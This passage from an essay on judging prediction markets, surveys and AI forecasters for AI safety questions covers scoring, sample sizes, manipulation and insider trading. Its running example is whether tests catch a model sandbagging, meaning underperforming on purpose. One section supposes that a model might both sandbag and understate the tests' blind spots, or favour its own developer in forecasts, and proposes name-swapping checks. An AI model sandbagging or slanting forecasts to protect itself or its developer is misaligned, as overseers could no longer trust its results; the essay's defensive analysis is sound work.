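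Using more systems doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Metaculus's survey found no clear link between mixing several models and accuracy. In its summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind because the weaker bots lowered its score. It seems better to choose two or three strong systems that use different models and search tools, and to keep their answers separate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this, publishing forecasts and reasons from three AI companies alongside experts' forecasts.

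### Asking a model about its own developer

Sponsors interested in AI safety will often want forecasts about the companies that make the forecasting models. Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, included a question on whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, and some of the bots ran on OpenAI's models. Models might forecast their own developers less accurately than other companies, since a developer decides what its model learns and how it responds to questions about the company, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

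The problem is more serious for the sandbagging question, because a model that sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities might also understate the chance that those tests miss something. Buyers couldn't detect this from its record on elections and share prices, where it would have no reason to mislead them.

A sponsor can cheaply check whether a model favors its own developer. It can put the question to models from several developers, including one it can run on its own computers, and repeat it with the companies' names swapped. If a model is much more optimistic about its own developer, and the difference exceeds the usual variation between runs, the sponsor should discard that model's forecast. Agreement between the forecasts is less reassuring, because a model may recognize its developer from other details, and models from different companies may share the same fault. For a question about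 whether a particular model is safe, the sponsor should rely on people and experiments, and treat that model's own forecast as something to investigate.

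## Testing whether the estimates are informative

A sponsor can judge forecasts from markets, panels and AI systems in the same way, by comparing them with estimates that cost little or nothing. Forecasts are informative if, over many questions, they get a better Brier score (or a better score under another proper scoring rule) than each of these:

- the base rate, which is the share of similar past questions that resolved yes
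- the sponsor's own estimates
- a cheap survey, such as the average answer from 20 people who spend five minutes on each question

Before it sees any forecasts, the sponsor should write down its own estimates and choose the past questions for the base rate. After seeing a market price of 70%, people easily convince themselves that they expected about 70% all along.

An LMSR provides part of this comparison automatically. The sponsor's loss on each question is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score between the opening and closing prices. If the sponsor opens every market at its own estimate, uses the same b throughout, and closes each market before the answer is public, its total loss measures how much traders improved on its estimates. If it makes a profit over many such markets, the closing prices were less accurate overall than its own estimates.

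### Calibrated but useless

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 sandbagging tests will miss a model trained to underperform, and 30 of the tests do.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30% for all 100 tests | 60% for 40 tests, 10% for the other 60 |
| Tests that missed the model | 30 of the 100 | 24 of the 40, and 6 of the 60 |
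| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first has only repeated the base rate. Suppose a different company relies on each test and has to decide whether to buy a $500,000 review. All 100 companies would buy one if they used the first forecaster's estimates, because 30% is above their 25% threshold. Only 40 would if they used the second forecaster's estimates, and the other 60 would together save $30 million on reviews and suffer $12 million of harm.

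Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is yes, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both forecasters. Separation measures how well the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. It is zero for the first forecaster and 0.06 for the second.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) applied this split to Kalshi's prices. Political markets had by far the worst calibration error of six categories, at 0.024, while sports markets had almost none. But political markets also had the most separation, 0.147 compared with 0.063 for sports, and a better Brier score than sports. Le weights each trade by its size, so a few huge political markets strongly influence these figures. A sponsor with enough past results can correct poor calibration by adjusting the forecasts, but adjustment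 can't make forecasts useful if they are 30% on every question.

### How many questions a test needs

To compare a market with a survey, a sponsor can subtract the market's Brier score from the survey's on each question and average the differences. If the true average improvement is δ and the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the test needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

resolved questions. The 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For an improvement of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is (2.8 × 5)², or 196.

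An improvement of 0.03 isn't tiny, since it is roughly what a market would achieve by correctly moving every estimate 17 points, for example from 58% to 75%. The markets on the University of Hong Kong's 28 replications beat the accompanying survey by only about 0.02, and confirming a difference that small would take about 440 questions.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If 20 questions come in groups of five, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as seven unrelated questions. Large datasets have the same problem. Le's study covered 353 million trades, but the margins of error grew about 50-fold after accounting for the many trades that concerned the same event. A sponsor should therefore count events rather than trades or daily prices.

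With only twenty questions, a sponsor has about a one in seven chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03. It could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.09. It can still learn some useful things:

- Whether the forecasts are badly wrong. If a market prices all twenty questions at 20%, about four should resolve yes. Six or more would happen by luck a fifth of the time, but ten or more would happen only 0.3% of the time.
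- Which method is better when they strongly disagree. If resolving a question costs money, the sponsor should resolve those where the market and the survey are furthest apart. Doubling the gap from 17 points to 35 cuts the number of questions needed to about 50, though the result then applies only to questions like those.
- Whether forecasters can predict results the sponsor already has. It could include a few experiments that it has run but not published, and score those forecasts immediately.
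- Whether anyone found something new. If a trader explains that the developer changed its test in March, and the sponsor can confirm this, the forecast has been useful whatever its Brier score.

### Trading volume and accuracy

Schwarz's analysis in Asterisk gives only limited support for trusting heavily traded markets without testing their estimates. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship for shorter markets. One explanation he suggests is that heavy trading goes to entertaining topics, and experts take time to arrive. Another is that a few people betting thousands of dollars can produce a large volume.

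This result is mildly encouraging, because most AI safety questions would run for longer than 90 days. But the topics that attract more trading probably also get more news coverage, which could improve forecasts by itself, so the result doesn't show that a sponsor can make a market more accurate by paying for trades.

In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) were able to score 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. They ranked these by dollars traded, number of transactions and number of traders, then measured how far the price a week before resolution was from the outcome. Their figures imply an average gap of 0.08 in the most popular quarter and 0.18 in the rest.

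The paper calls a market well calibrated if its price is within 0.25 of the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is misleading, because a market that correctly puts an event at 60% will always fail. Donald Trump's contract for the 2024 election failed because it stood at 66.7% a week before he won, though that could easily have been a good forecast. The popular markets may therefore have done better partly because their outcomes were more obvious. The less popular markets also averaged $5.8 million in trading, so they aren't much like a market on a sandbagging test.

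Le's results are more useful because they show what prices have meant in different settings. For each kind of market, Le fitted

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + m ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the price and q is how often the event happened. If a is near zero and m is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts trading a week before resolution, m was 1.83, so a price of 70% meant a probability of about 83%. More than a month before resolution, prices were too close to 50% in five of the six categories.

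If a safety question behaved like a political one that is more than a month from resolution, a price of 30% would imply a probability of about 19%, and the company with the 25% threshold should skip the review. But nobody has measured this for AI safety questions, and about half of the variation in Le's slopes is estimation noise. It makes sense to be more careful with prices near a threshold when the question is far from resolution, but not to apply Le's formula mechanically.

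In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades happened at less accurate prices, with m at 1.19 for trades of one contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The pattern wasn't reliable on Polymarket.

### Prices that reflect one person or nobody

If a market opens at 40% and is still at 40% a month later, traders may agree with the price or may never have looked at it. The sponsor can ask the people it invited whether they looked, and pay a small fee for a note from anyone who studied the question and decided not to trade.

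The sponsor can also open the same question at 30% for one group of traders and 70% for another. If the groups have information, the two prices should move towards each other. If neither price moves, both are still just the numbers the sponsor chose. With b = $100 and traders who think the probability is 50%, this test costs about $17 on average.

One trader can also set the whole price. With an LMSR, the sponsor can easily calculate what the price would have been without that person's trades. Suppose a market with b = $100 opens at 50%, one trader buys 139 Yes contracts and everybody else buys 20 No contracts in total. The price closes at 77%, but without the largest trader it would be 45%. (The others might have traded differently too, so this is only a rough check.)

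That trader could be the researcher who ran the experiment, whom a subsidy should attract. The sponsor should ask for the evidence and have somebody check it instead of discarding the price.

Counting accounts can hide how concentrated trading is. A better measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each trader's share of the volume. This gives the number of equal-sized traders that would produce the same concentration. By this measure, the popular markets that Mancino and colleagues studied had the equivalent of more than 70 traders, and the less popular ones had about 10 to 23. Posting offers is even more concentrated. According to *Polymarket-v1 Database*, 1% of the accounts that posted offers supplied 84% of the volume.

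### Manipulation by an interested party

A developer might want the sandbagging question to have a low price. In a market with b = $100, it could push the price from 50% to 20% by staking $92, and the company might then skip a $500,000 review. If 50% was right, the developer would lose $22 on average. Even with b at $10,400, the average loss would be only about $2,300.

Manipulation also gives other traders a chance to profit, because anyone who knows that 50% is right can expect to earn that $2,300 by pushing the price back. In a busy market somebody will probably do this, but in a neglected one the wrong price could last until the company makes its decision.

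The usual sign of manipulation is a large trade shortly before a decision, with no news to explain it. A sponsor can protect itself by using the average price over the last 30 days. A developer that pushes the price down by 30 points on the last day would then move the average by only one point. The sponsor should also ask traders to disclose their employers, and ask anyone who moves the price a lot to explain why.

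### AI company staff with confidential information

Staff at the developer may already know the answer to the sandbagging question, and some AI company employees seem to bet on what they know. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. Thirteen of those accounts, all new, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser.

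The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before the deadline.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering. They allege that the engineer used Google's internal data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). In September the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

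Some people think insiders should trade. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the incentive to "divulge information to the market". The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidizing important markets because they could show the public and policymakers what is happening inside AI labs. The argument has some force because labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. If employees know that a test is broken, a price that includes their knowledge will be more accurate than one that doesn't.

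An employee who can profit from a secret has a reason to keep it until they have finished buying. Outsiders may also stop doing research if they expect to lose money to people who already know the answer. And some information is dangerous to reveal. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this problem with bets on military action. Similarly, if the price rises on a question about whether someone can steal a model, attackers could infer that the developer has a weakness.

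The known AI cases also suggest that letting insiders trade has little benefit. Most of the bets were on product launches, and the 13 new accounts appeared within 40 hours of the browser's announcement. A sponsor gains little from learning a launch date two days early. Insiders might reveal more about safety over a longer period, but these cases don't show it. For now, the case against insider trading seems stronger, so a sponsor should exclude the developer's staff. It could instead ask the developer to let its staff answer an anonymous survey with no money at stake.

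In the US, the CFTC's enforcement director said in a speech that the agency would prosecute people who trade on misappropriated information, but that traders may use private information they rightfully own (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). An independent team that runs its own sandbagging experiment should therefore normally be able to trade on the result. If the team signed a confidentiality agreement to get access to the test, it needs legal advice before trading. The courts are still working out the limits. In October 2026, a judge was considering whether a former special forces soldier's bet on the removal of Venezuela's president counted as insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

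A sponsor can't assume that employers have rules against insider trading. OpenAI explicitly bans such bets, but Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 firms it contacted had explicit rules. Exchanges have some rules of their own. For example, Kalshi's contract on Tesla's production excludes anyone with important nonpublic information (Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*). In June 2026, Kalshi also began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*.

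Exchanges can look for accounts that win too often. The chance of winning ten unrelated bets at 30 cents each by luck is about 6 in a million, so someone who does it was either very lucky or knew something other traders didn't. A sponsor with one question can't see this pattern, so it should verify traders' employers before trading begins and check for new accounts that make one large bet just before an announcement.

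### Traders who can cause the event

The CFTC has warned exchanges about markets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event (Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). Traders can also control the outcome of the sandbagging question, because a team can buy Yes and then publish.

With b = $10,400, anyone who can guarantee a yes on the sandbagging question can earn up to about $7,200. The sponsor wants this money to motivate a team to run and publish a fair experiment, but it could also motivate an employee to weaken the test. To prevent this, the sponsor can name an independent team to run the experiment, forbid that team and the developer's staff from trading, and limit how much anyone else can win.

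None of these precautions is good enough for a market on a harmful event. If the power grid market had a subsidy large enough to pay for $2,000 of research, someone who could shut down the grid could make nearly $1 million. A panel can estimate the same risk without rewarding anyone for causing a shutdown.

### Disputed resolution

Traders forecast what the judge will decide, which may differ from what happened. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of failing, and the judge has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer whether the test fails or passes. The market price should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Bad rules would lead the company to buy its review even though the real risk is below its threshold.

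The resolution rules may be unclear if the price stays far from both 0% and 100% after the facts are public, or if traders' notes are mostly about the wording. A sponsor can find many of these problems before launch by asking three outsiders to resolve the question for each of ten imaginary results. If they disagree on any result, the rules need work. The rules should also name a replacement judge and say when the sponsor will cancel the market and return everyone's stakes. To measure the remaining risk, the sponsor can separately ask forecasters how likely a wrong or disputed ruling is.

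### A randomized pilot

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a larger subsidy produces better forecasts on obscure research questions. The replication projects didn't assign different subsidies to questions at random, and the 2023 Polymarket pilot didn't measure accuracy. A sponsor could run the experiment on questions about whether published AI results hold up when another team reruns the code, since the answers would arrive within weeks.

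It would choose 294 questions that it puts at close to 50% and assign them randomly to three groups:

| Group | Questions | Most the sponsor would pay per question | Most it would pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid survey | 98 | $70 | $6,860 |
| LMSR with b = $100 | 98 | $69 | $6,793 |
| LMSR with b = $1,000 | 98 | $693 | $67,928 |

The survey and the small market cost about the same, so comparing them tests the effect of the method, while comparing the small and large markets tests the effect of more money. A trader whose research would move a price from 50% to 80% or 20% earns about $19 on average in the small market and $193 in the large one. The larger sum pays for perhaps a few hours' work, so testing whether a market can pay for a $2,000 experiment would take a much bigger budget.

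For each question, the sponsor would record how much the market price improved on the sponsor's own estimate, using the price on a date fixed in advance that falls before anyone announces the result. Comparing separate groups of questions takes more data than comparing two forecasts of the same question. If the improvements have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.06 between two groups would take 98 questions per group, and detecting 0.03 would take 392. The 0.15 is a guess, so the sponsor should measure the actual standard deviation after the first 60 questions and adjust the total number of questions.

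The test should also assign people to the groups at random. If everyone could trade in every market, they would spend their time on the questions with larger subsidies, and the markets with smaller subsidies would look worse than they would on their own. Separate groups also avoid a weakness of the replication projects, where the same people answered the survey and then traded. Questions about the same paper should go into the same group, and the analysis should treat them as related.

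A sponsor that can afford only 20 questions per group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more in the Brier score. It could still ask participants to log their hours and sources to see whether the larger reward led anyone to read the code or run an experiment. Before starting either version, the sponsor should write down how large an improvement would justify spending up to $624 more per question.
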